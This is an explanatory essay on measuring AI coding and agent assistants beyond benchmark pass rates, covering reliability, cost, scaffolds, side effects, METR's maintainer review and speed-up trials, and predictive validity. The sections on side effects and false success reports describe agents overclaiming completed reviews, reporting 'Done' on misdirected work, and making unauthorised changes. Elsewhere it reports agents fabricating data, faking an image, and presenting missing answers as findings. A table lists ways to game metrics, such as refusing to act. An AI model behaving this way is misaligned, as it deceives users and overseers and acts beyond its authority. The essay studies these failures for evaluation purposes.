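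When tasks are realistic, people can disagree about whether an attempt succeeded. In ShellBench, the assistant chose the correct restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts (98%), but only 26% passed. Most of the others failed solely because the assistant hadn't named all the files that supported its choice. The request asked for those sources, so the failures are legitimate under the rules, but a user who only wanted a restaurant would call nearly all of them successes. A SWE-bench task with sound tests leaves less room for this kind of disagreement.

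The other argument is that ability carries over from the tested tasks to the rest. Wang and colleagues accept that better programming could speed up work in many fields, because those fields use software. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found a more direct connection when it compared 48 human workers with four agent set-ups. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, including design tasks that people did by eye with a mouse. Their work was much faster and cheaper but of lower quality, and some invented data to produce a plausible result. Coding skill was clearly useful outside software, but it wasn't enough. These were 2025 agents, and newer ones may do better. A validator still has to measure how well one score predicts success at other work.

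The amount of transfer a validator needs to assume depends on the claim. The insurance company's written claim covers only small, clearly reported bugs in its own Python code, so the company should look only at the pass rate on tasks of this type. The salesperson's claim that the assistant is "excellent at software engineering" also covers the features, the unexplained faults and the design reviews, and would need evidence about each.

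## Measuring what a pass rate leaves out

Reweighting adjusts a pass rate to match the users' mix of tasks, but the pass rate still only counts successes. Suppose two coding assistants each pass 80% of a company's tasks. One fails on the same tasks every time, costs 30 cents a task and reports when it hasn't finished. The other fails unpredictably, costs two dollars a task, sometimes deletes files nobody mentioned and reports success even when it has failed. Most buyers would want the first, but they couldn't tell which one it was from the pass rates.

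### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two statistics describe repeated attempts at the same task. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and attempts are independent, the averages over $T$ tasks are

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^{\,k}.$$

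With $k=1$, both equal the ordinary pass rate.

One agent might have an 80% chance of passing each task, while another always passes four fifths of the tasks and never passes the rest. Each would pass about 400 tasks in a single run of 500, so only repeated runs can distinguish them. Over two runs, the first agent would pass about 64% of the tasks both times, and the second would pass 80%. Over eight runs, the first agent's pass^8, the share of tasks it passes every time, would be $0.8^8$, or about 17%, and the second's would still be 80%.

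Real agents fall in between. *τ-bench*, which introduced pass^k, reports that GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks in 2024 and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 2%.

A validator doesn't know the true probabilities, so they run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and average these estimates over the tasks:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass\textasciicircum}k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

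For a task with 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^2 is $28/45$, or 62%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate gives 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. Estimating pass^k requires at least $k$ runs.

The right statistic depends on whether the user can make several attempts and recognise a good result. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can run an agent five times and keep a solution that works, so pass@5 is relevant. A high pass@5 is of no use if nobody can tell which attempt worked. A customer who wants a refund gets one attempt, and a company handling thousands of such requests needs nearly all of them to succeed.

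### How much scores change between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran SWE-bench Verified ten times with each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words). The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make a model produce the same output every time.

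On one Django task at temperature zero, two runs began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file, and put its change in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and fixed the problem.

These were open models, some of them small. Koc and colleagues found a similar spread on ShellBench with much newer ones:

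| Agent | Attempts per task ($k$) | All succeed | Pass rate | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ShellBench | 3 | 48.8% | 62.5% | 75.1% |
| All 19 models, ShellBench | 3 | 26.5% | 42.9% | 59.9% |

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated that, with the typical variation they saw, reliably detecting a five-point improvement takes two runs of each agent, a two-point improvement takes about nine, and a one-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply to the same 500 tasks. More runs don't show how an agent would do on other tasks, so a validator who only wants a better estimate of the average usually learns more from new tasks than from repeats.

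### When the machine changes the score

Repeated runs can't correct for a difference in hardware. An agent on a coding benchmark installs software and runs programs, so it can fail because its container runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes testing the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit.

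Removing the resource cap raised the score by 6 points. Raising the cap to about three times the recommended resources reduced container crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models started by installing several large libraries, which under the strict limit used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and could succeed under the same limit.

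The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic concludes that leads below 3 points deserve scepticism unless the set-ups are documented and matched. If one developer used strict limits and another used none, even a six-point lead on Terminal-Bench could come from the machines alone. Each score also has random error.

### Four kinds of reliability

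An agent that gives the same result every time on a benchmark may still fail when a customer words the request differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore measured four kinds of reliability drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 GAIA questions and 26 τ-bench airline tasks with verified answers. They ran each task five times, then again with reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberate tool failures.

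- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs give the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources. It remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.
- *Robustness* is whether performance holds up when conditions change. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same request was reworded.
- *Predictability* is whether an agent's stated confidence indicates when it will succeed. Agents became better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they didn't become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.
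- *Safety* is how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the result is. Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation.

The two parts of predictability are easy to confuse. An agent that says it is 80% confident about every task and passes 80% of them has estimated its success rate perfectly, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check.

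Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The study used one scaffold per benchmark and a judge model to assess safety, so results could differ for other products.

Reliability scores also need to be read alongside a pass rate. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that passed. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each task scores 0.36. An agent that always passes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, but so does an agent that fails every task every time. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

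### What a better score costs

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), also led from Princeton, reports cost alongside accuracy. Its team ran nine models on nine benchmarks, using a shared harness that recorded every model call. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000.

For each benchmark, HAL plots the *Pareto frontier*, the agents that offer the best accuracy for their cost. The frontier included the most expensive agent on only one of the nine benchmarks and the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash on seven. Since prices change (o3's fell by 80% after its release), HAL also records the number of tokens used.

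Newer models differ just as much. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts at an estimated $1.10 each, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at $0.19. Dividing cost by pass rate gives about $1.76 per success for Astra and $0.31 for Sol.

More reasoning effort doesn't always improve scores. On HAL, it gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, but on ShellBench, 18 of 19 models scored higher at their highest setting than at their lowest. The ShellBench models are about a year newer, but that may not be the only reason for the difference, because the tasks and settings also differ. A validator should therefore test the setting that users will have.

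### How much the scaffold matters

Koc and colleagues ran their models in five scaffolds, which they call harnesses. Typically, the best and worst models differed by 47.9 points in the same scaffold, while the best and worst scaffolds differed by 8.3 points for the same model. The scaffold mattered more among the five highest-scoring models, where the typical gap was 9.6 points between scaffolds and 7.9 between models. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% in a scaffold called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.9 points, while the three best models' averages were within 1.1 points of each other. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, which ranked third of the five scaffolds on average.

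Changing the set-up can even reverse a ranking. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran each model in the same plain command-line scaffold and blocked access to the original fixes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. The developers' own figures were 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for GPT-5.4. CAIS found that GPT-5.4 gained about four points when it ran in OpenAI's Codex instead, so the scaffold explains part of the reversal.

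HAL compared scaffolds built for a single benchmark with a general-purpose scaffold. The specialised scaffolds scored higher in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the general one was usually cheaper. A buyer whose staff will use a general assistant should therefore expect it to score lower than a specialised scaffold would.

### Damage done along the way

A pass rate treats all failures alike. The HAL paper points out that a web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. It also reports transcripts in which agents booked flights with the wrong card.

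An agent can also do damage in a run that passes. In τ-bench, an agent can pass even if it returned a customer's order without asking for the confirmation the policy requires. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks, in which a program checked for changes the user hadn't authorised. The program found such changes in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal, most often when the request was ambiguous.

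To pass a ShellBench task, an attempt must meet safety criteria as well as correctness criteria. Of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion. Without the safety criteria, the overall pass rate would have been about 48% instead of 43%.

Not all of these safety failures are harmful. An agent could fail one criterion by leaving a school pickup out of a plan. The judge model was also unreliable at identifying safety failures, since people confirmed only 10 of 17 in a sample. Because one deleted database matters more than a dozen missing details, a validator should read the flagged cases and describe the worst ones.

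### Failures that agents report as successes

A failed task does less harm if the assistant admits it. Suppose two assistants each pass 80 of 100 tasks. The first reports all 20 failures, so everything it describes as finished is correct. The second describes 10 of its failures as finished, so its users have to check 90 supposedly finished results to find the 10 that are wrong.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how often AI agents claim to have done work they haven't. They asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to read in full, then used the transcripts to check which files the agents had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. In 774 of 1,140 reviews, the agent had missed at least one file. It falsely claimed a complete review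 in 409 of these, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152.

Two models with similar completion rates differed in how honestly they reported their work. Claude Opus 5 opened every file in 39% of its reviews and GPT-5.6 Sol in 41%. When they missed files, Opus 5 admitted it in 25 of 61 reviews and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 of 59. Agents that made false claims about which files they had opened missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

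Agents can also make false claims after doing most of the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", although it had sent the work to the wrong branch.

Agents may be less likely to falsely claim success when someone can check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks and 47% of the shop tasks they failed. The figure was 3% for telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The tasks differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that checking reduced false claims.

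### Questions, approvals and the user's time

An agent can avoid unauthorised actions by asking permission for everything, but then the user has to supervise it. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026). They tested Fo, a personal assistant made by their company, Wajo, in a simulated world of businesses and people, with a model playing the user.

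Some tasks contained a trap, such as a user saying "see what Dana thinks" about a draft email without approving it for sending. Each trap had a matched control, a nearly identical task in which acting was correct, so an assistant couldn't do well by refusing everything. The completion score came from a separate set of ordinary errands.

| System | Errands completed | Traps without a violation | Controls passed | User replies per trust task | User replies per control |
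|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, basic instructions | 51% | 72% | 94% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, basic instructions | 64% | 75% | 94% | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% | 0.82 | 0.42 |

Fo's guardrails hold back a risky message until the user approves it. They reduced violations, added few replies and hardly changed task completion. Most of the extra replies came with the rest of Fo's scaffold. On the controls, where the user always said yes, Fo needed more than twice as many replies as Opus 5.5.

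The counts are rough because Wajo was testing its own product and the simulated user sometimes replied to progress reports as well as questions. They also weight every interruption equally. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) proposes limiting how much of the user's attention each agent can use, and measuring that use by more than the number of questions.

The time spent checking finished work can also cost more than the model. The insurance company's written claim allowed $2 and ten minutes of review for each bug, with at least half of the fixes good enough to accept. At $60 an hour for a programmer's time, each attempt costs $12, or $24 per accepted fix if half are accepted. Using a model that costs 20 cents per attempt would reduce that to $20.40, while halving the review time instead would reduce it to $14.

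### A minimum set of extra measures

A validator can collect most of what a pass rate leaves out by running each task five times and keeping the transcripts. For the insurance company, five runs on each of 100 of its own bugs would cost at most $1,000 at two dollars per run, and it would also need time to check the results. The report should also name the scaffold, the effort setting, and the memory and time limits.

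Each of these measures becomes a target once developers know buyers look at it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that tuning a system to reliability scores could create false confidence. For each measure, the last two columns of the table give an easy way to improve the figure without improving the assistant, and a second figure that would reveal this had been done.

| Measure | What to report | Easy way to game it | What to report beside it |
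|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | pass^5 and the pass rate | Practise on the test tasks until results stop varying | pass^5 on new tasks |
| Cost | Dollars, tokens and minutes per completed task | Skip checking the work | Pass rate and false claims of success |
| Side effects | Share of passes with an unauthorised change, and the worst cases | Refuse to act, or ask about everything | Success on matched controls |
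| Honest reporting | Share of failures that the agent described as finished | Add a vague warning to every report | Share of successes that carried a warning |
| Burden on the user | Questions, approvals and review time per task | Guess instead of asking | Unauthorised changes |

Skipping checks on its work is an especially tempting way to make an assistant look cheaper, and it could easily make the assistant worse. On three of HAL's benchmarks, agents that checked their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, though this is only a correlation.

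## Testing whether scores predict results in use

An assistant may be of little use to its users even if it passes suitable tasks at a fair price and without gaming the benchmark. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts results in real use. Measuring it requires collecting both and comparing them.

Testing whether benchmark scores predict results in use requires several systems, a score for each, and a result that somebody cares about, such as the share of changes a project accepts or the hours its programmers save. Employers check hiring tests in this way, by comparing applicants' scores with how well they later do the job. Each system has to run with the same model, scaffold and settings on the benchmark and in use. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, point out that researchers rarely validate AI benchmarks against results in deployment.

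### Patches that pass the tests and patches that maintainers accept

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study that comes close to this for SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's counts imply that 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

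The maintainers reviewed the changes in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each one. They either accepted a change or requested revisions, and gave their main reason. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. Reviewers differ in taste, and standards change over the years, so METR treated the 68% as the highest acceptance rate any author could expect from this panel.

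The headline result depends on how METR used that figure. It counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection, so each model had a test pass rate and a lower acceptance rate. The average gap between the two was 34.9 percentage points. METR then divided the acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The test pass rates stayed the same, because every human-written change passes the tests. If $A$ is the average pass rate and $M$ the average acceptance rate before the adjustment, then

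$$A - M = 34.9, \qquad A - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2.$$

Solving these gives an $A$ of about 57.6% and an $M$ of about 22.7%, which the adjustment raises to 33.4%. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. Based on these averages, the share rejected is closer to 60% before the adjustment and 40% after it.

The adjustment assumes that fussy reviewing hurts human and AI patches equally. It may not, because the human changes had already been through one review before the projects merged them, and a maintainer might recognise them. The 68% also rests on only 47 decisions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points, which is sizeable at either end. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

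Some patches failed review because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code, which fits the earlier evidence that SWE-bench's tests pass some incorrect patches. Others worked but were rejected because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Reviewers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of the failures were due to untidy code and fewer to broken code. GPT-5 wrote noticeably untidier code than the Claude models.

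METR also converted both sets of verdicts into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Model, in order of release | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
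| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length, and METR trusts only the overall difference in level. GPT-5 ranks second when scored by the tests but level with the oldest model when judged by the maintainers. The rank correlation between the columns is about 0.46, but five models are too few to estimate it precisely.

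METR lists several limits to its study, which covered part of one benchmark with one scaffold. Newer models might do better. The maintainers had none of the automated checks that usually accompany a review, but METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. It also found signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the difference is barely distinguishable from noise when only the best models of their day are included. The gap between the two measures varied by project, from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest, where one maintainer judged every case.

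A smaller study by METR in August 2025 estimated how long it takes to repair a patch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing patch, on tasks that had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours. If that guess is right, a patch that a maintainer rejects could still save most of the work, and a count of accepted patches would not show this.

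### Whether assistants make programmers faster

Programmers may finish sooner with an assistant even if their project would reject its first draft, so METR also measured time directly. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took longer when AI was allowed. Leading models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, so a reader of those scores would have expected AI to save time.

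In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives the results of both trials:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

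METR thinks the newer tools probably did speed developers up, and by more than these figures suggest. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay (which METR had cut from $150 to $50 an hour), so some of the keenest AI users didn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had left out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, which made their hours hard to count.

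Withheld tasks can make a trial greatly understate the time AI saves. Suppose AI saves a developer 10% of the time on six tasks and 60% on four others, and all ten would take equally long by hand. The true saving is 30%, but the trial measures 10% if the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most. Some of this had also happened in the 2025 trial. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

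The slowdown is therefore good evidence that scores in early 2025 were a poor guide to time saved, but it no longer fairly describes coding assistants. Later evidence suggests large gains but doesn't measure them well. In a May 2026 survey by METR, respondents' median estimates were that AI made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how far such impressions had been from measured times. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

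METR is considering other designs, each with a drawback. If METR set the tasks, developers couldn't choose easy ones, but the tasks would be less like their own work. Assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it would stop them from withholding individual tasks, but would drive away more of those who refuse to work without AI.

### Freelance projects and office work

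Outside programming, the closest thing to a result in use is whether a client would accept the work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on real freelance projects that a professional has already completed. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video and data analysis, worth more than $140,000 in all, according to Epoch AI. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI. Human judges compare each agent's work with the professional's, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

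When the index appeared, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. The rise doesn't come from the models alone, because the set-ups had also improved. They now included professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a separate critic agent that sent poor work back for revision. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the others up to $50, because its tokens cost more.

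The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human judges. It adjusted the AI judge until its verdicts on four earlier models matched the human average of 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models. The AI judge reported 17.9% for GPT-5.5, where people found 6.25%, and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, where people found 8.33%. But it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't contain. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and agents are still not good at operating that kind of software.

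OpenAI's GDPval covers other professional work and relies on expert graders too. OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* reports that in an early round of such comparisons, AI lost to human experts mostly because it formatted results poorly or didn't follow instructions exactly. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on both benchmarks rise. They add that the tasks are well defined and self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

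Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models. Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newest models, including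 the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, also fell short of the staff standard.

### Measured outcomes in health and education

Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in which, they argue, a system did well on its benchmark and badly in use. Few of them include a measured outcome for the people affected, and the clearest ones involve older predictive software. A widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had done well in its developer's own validation. In hospitals it missed 67% of cases while raising an alarm for 18% of patients. (A table in the same paper describes that hospital check as showing reasonable accuracy, which is hard to square with those numbers.)

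Another case is an algorithm that picked patients for extra care by predicting the cost of their care. It predicted cost well, but cost was a poor proxy for need, so among patients with the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. More accurate cost predictions would not have revealed this problem. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients among those the algorithm enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

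The measured benefit of therapy chatbots depends on when researchers measure it. Users of Woebot had fewer symptoms after two to three weeks, but reviews of such chatbots find only weak and mixed evidence of benefit later. In education, tutoring software can match human tutors on the kinds of problem that students practise, but few studies measure whether students can then solve different ones. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest measuring the change in what a person can do, and they distinguish two kinds of change. One is the difference between a student's work with and without the assistant on the same day, which measures help. The other is the change in the student's unaided work over a term of using the assistant, which measures learning. An assistant could improve one of these results and worsen the other.

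These cases prove that a system can score well and still do badly in use. They can't show how often that happens, because Mondal and Bhardwaj looked for failures. A study of predictive validity has to also include systems whose scores correctly predicted their results.

### Reasons to give scores some credit

Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that, after models had equal preparation, two benchmarks ranked about 88% of pairs of models in the same order. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, is based on the assumption that scores are related in roughly this way. If one broad ability lies behind most scores, a buyer could learn something about a model's legal work from a coding benchmark, even though it contains no legal tasks. The mismatch between benchmark tasks and users' requests would then matter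 less.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) offers support from outside the benchmarks. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI on over 6,000 text-based tasks taken from American job descriptions. The researchers found that AI had improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few.

The shared ability isn't enough to choose between models with similar overall scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. A company that chose its coding assistant by the overall index would pick the model with the lower software engineering score. Epoch AI also warns that the recent acceleration in its index may not extend to work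 that is hard to check, since developers can most easily train models on tasks with checkable answers.

Scores can also be too low, because users can send work back for changes. Suppose maintainers accept 40% of an assistant's first attempts and, after one round of comments, half of the rest. The final acceptance rate is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5$, or 70%, with an average of 1.6 reviews per task. People also use AI at work mostly for part of a task, according to polling by Epoch AI. They can learn little from an automation rate of 15.8% about how much the other 84% of the work might help them.

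### When every score rises with time

Newer models do better on nearly every benchmark, and they are probably more useful too. Any two quantities that climb year after year will correlate, whether or not they have anything else in common. To see what is left without the common trend, a validator can calculate the *partial correlation*. With $s$ for the score, $u$ for usefulness and $t$ for the release date, it is

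$$r_{su\cdot t} = \frac{r_{su} - r_{st}\,r_{ut}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{st}^2)(1-r_{ut}^2)}}.$$

Suppose score and usefulness correlate at 0.85, and each correlates with release date at 0.9. Controlling for release date, the correlation between score and usefulness is $0.04/0.19$, or about 0.21. Among models of the same age, the score would then be a weak guide to which is more useful. METR's five models are an example of this problem because the tests ranked them in exactly the order of their release, so release date alone would have given the same prediction.

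The raw correlation may still reflect a real connection between scores and usefulness. Developers improve models over time with more computing power and better methods, which may well raise both. Removing the effect of release date removes this connection along with any coincidental one. The raw correlation supports claims about generations, for example that models from 2026 are more useful than models from 2024. But buyers usually compare products from the same few months, so the informative evidence for them comes from models of about the same age.

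### A predictive study with four systems

Suppose the insurance company wants to know whether public benchmark scores predict anything about its own claims software. It takes four current assistants and the last 60 small bugs that its programmers fixed, choosing the bugs from the records so that nobody can hold any back. Each assistant attempts all 60. The maintainers review the 240 results in random order without knowing the source, with 20 of the programmers' own fixes mixed in. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 43 hours. Invented results might look like this:

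| Assistant | Public benchmark score | Fixes accepted, out of 60 | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 42 | 70% |
| B | 80% | 32 | 53% |
| C | 72% | 33 | 55% |
| D | 60% | 22 | 37% |

The benchmark ranked the four systems correctly except that it swapped B and C, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. This is weak evidence, because four of the 24 possible orders agree with the benchmark at least this well, so a benchmark that ranked systems at random would do as well one time in six. Even a perfect match would happen by chance once in 24. Adding a much weaker model would raise the correlation without making the benchmark more useful, because everyone already knows that model would rank last.

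Results on individual bugs give much more information than the four averages. Suppose the maintainers accepted only A's fix for 14 bugs, only B's for 4, and either both or neither for the other 42. If A and B were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time, so the company can be fairly confident that A is better than B on bugs like these. It needs to choose the pair beforehand, though, because four assistants make six pairs, and one pair may look different by chance.

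Before buying A, the company also needs to check that it is good enough. Its written claim required the maintainers to accept at least half of the fixes. A meets that requirement because its true acceptance rate, measured at 70%, could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 80%. B's measured rate was 53%, but its true rate could be as low as 41%. The company should use these raw figures rather than divide them by the acceptance rate for the programmers' own fixes, as METR did. Dividing shows how close an assistant comes to human work, but the company still loses time when a fussy maintainer sends back a fix.

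In this example the benchmark scores exceed the acceptance rates by 15 to 27 points, but the gap may differ for the next product, so taking 20 points off its score can't replace the reviews. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, the AI judge matched people on the models used to adjust it but overstated the results of the next two by a factor of two to three, while still ranking the models well. A decision to buy depends on the score itself as well as the ranking, as Koyejo argued, so the company has to collect a new sample of accepted and rejected fixes whenever the product changes.

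## Building private tests and watching real use

A company that has to re-test every new product can save work by keeping a private test set of tasks that aren't on the public web and that model developers don't have. Tasks from its own work also resemble its users' requests more closely than those in a public benchmark. But the set has to be large enough, stay secret and change as the work changes. Even a good set can't show how people will react to an assistant over weeks of use.

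### Turning logged requests into tasks

Cursor built its private test, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions. According to Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, the company traces finished code back to the request that produced it, so each task has a real request and a known solution. The requests are short and often vague. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one that contains only an error report and the word "fix", and another in which the user blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model corrects them.

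The insurance company could build a smaller set from a year of its programmers' requests. It would sort the requests by type and draw tasks at random within each type. With 50 tasks of one type, a pass rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. With 100 tasks, the margin is about 8 points. The sample should include requests that went badly. CursorBench starts from code that engineers committed, so it probably contains few requests that agents failed completely and engineers then dropped.

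Next, the company removes names, addresses, policy numbers and passwords. Hong and colleagues did this for UXBench with fixed rules and a language model on their own machines, and they used logs only from people who had consented. Removing data can break a task. For example, if a bug appears only when a policy number begins with zero, the replacement number must too. The company can rerun the reference solution to check whether the task still works.

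People should write the acceptance criteria before they see any assistant's work, because a plausible answer can change their minds about what the request required. For the one-word "fix" request, the criteria might be that the error no longer occurs, the existing tests pass and no unrelated file has changed. For the request that blames the wrong code, the criteria should also require the assistant to tell the user about the mistake.

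### Measuring a model judge against people

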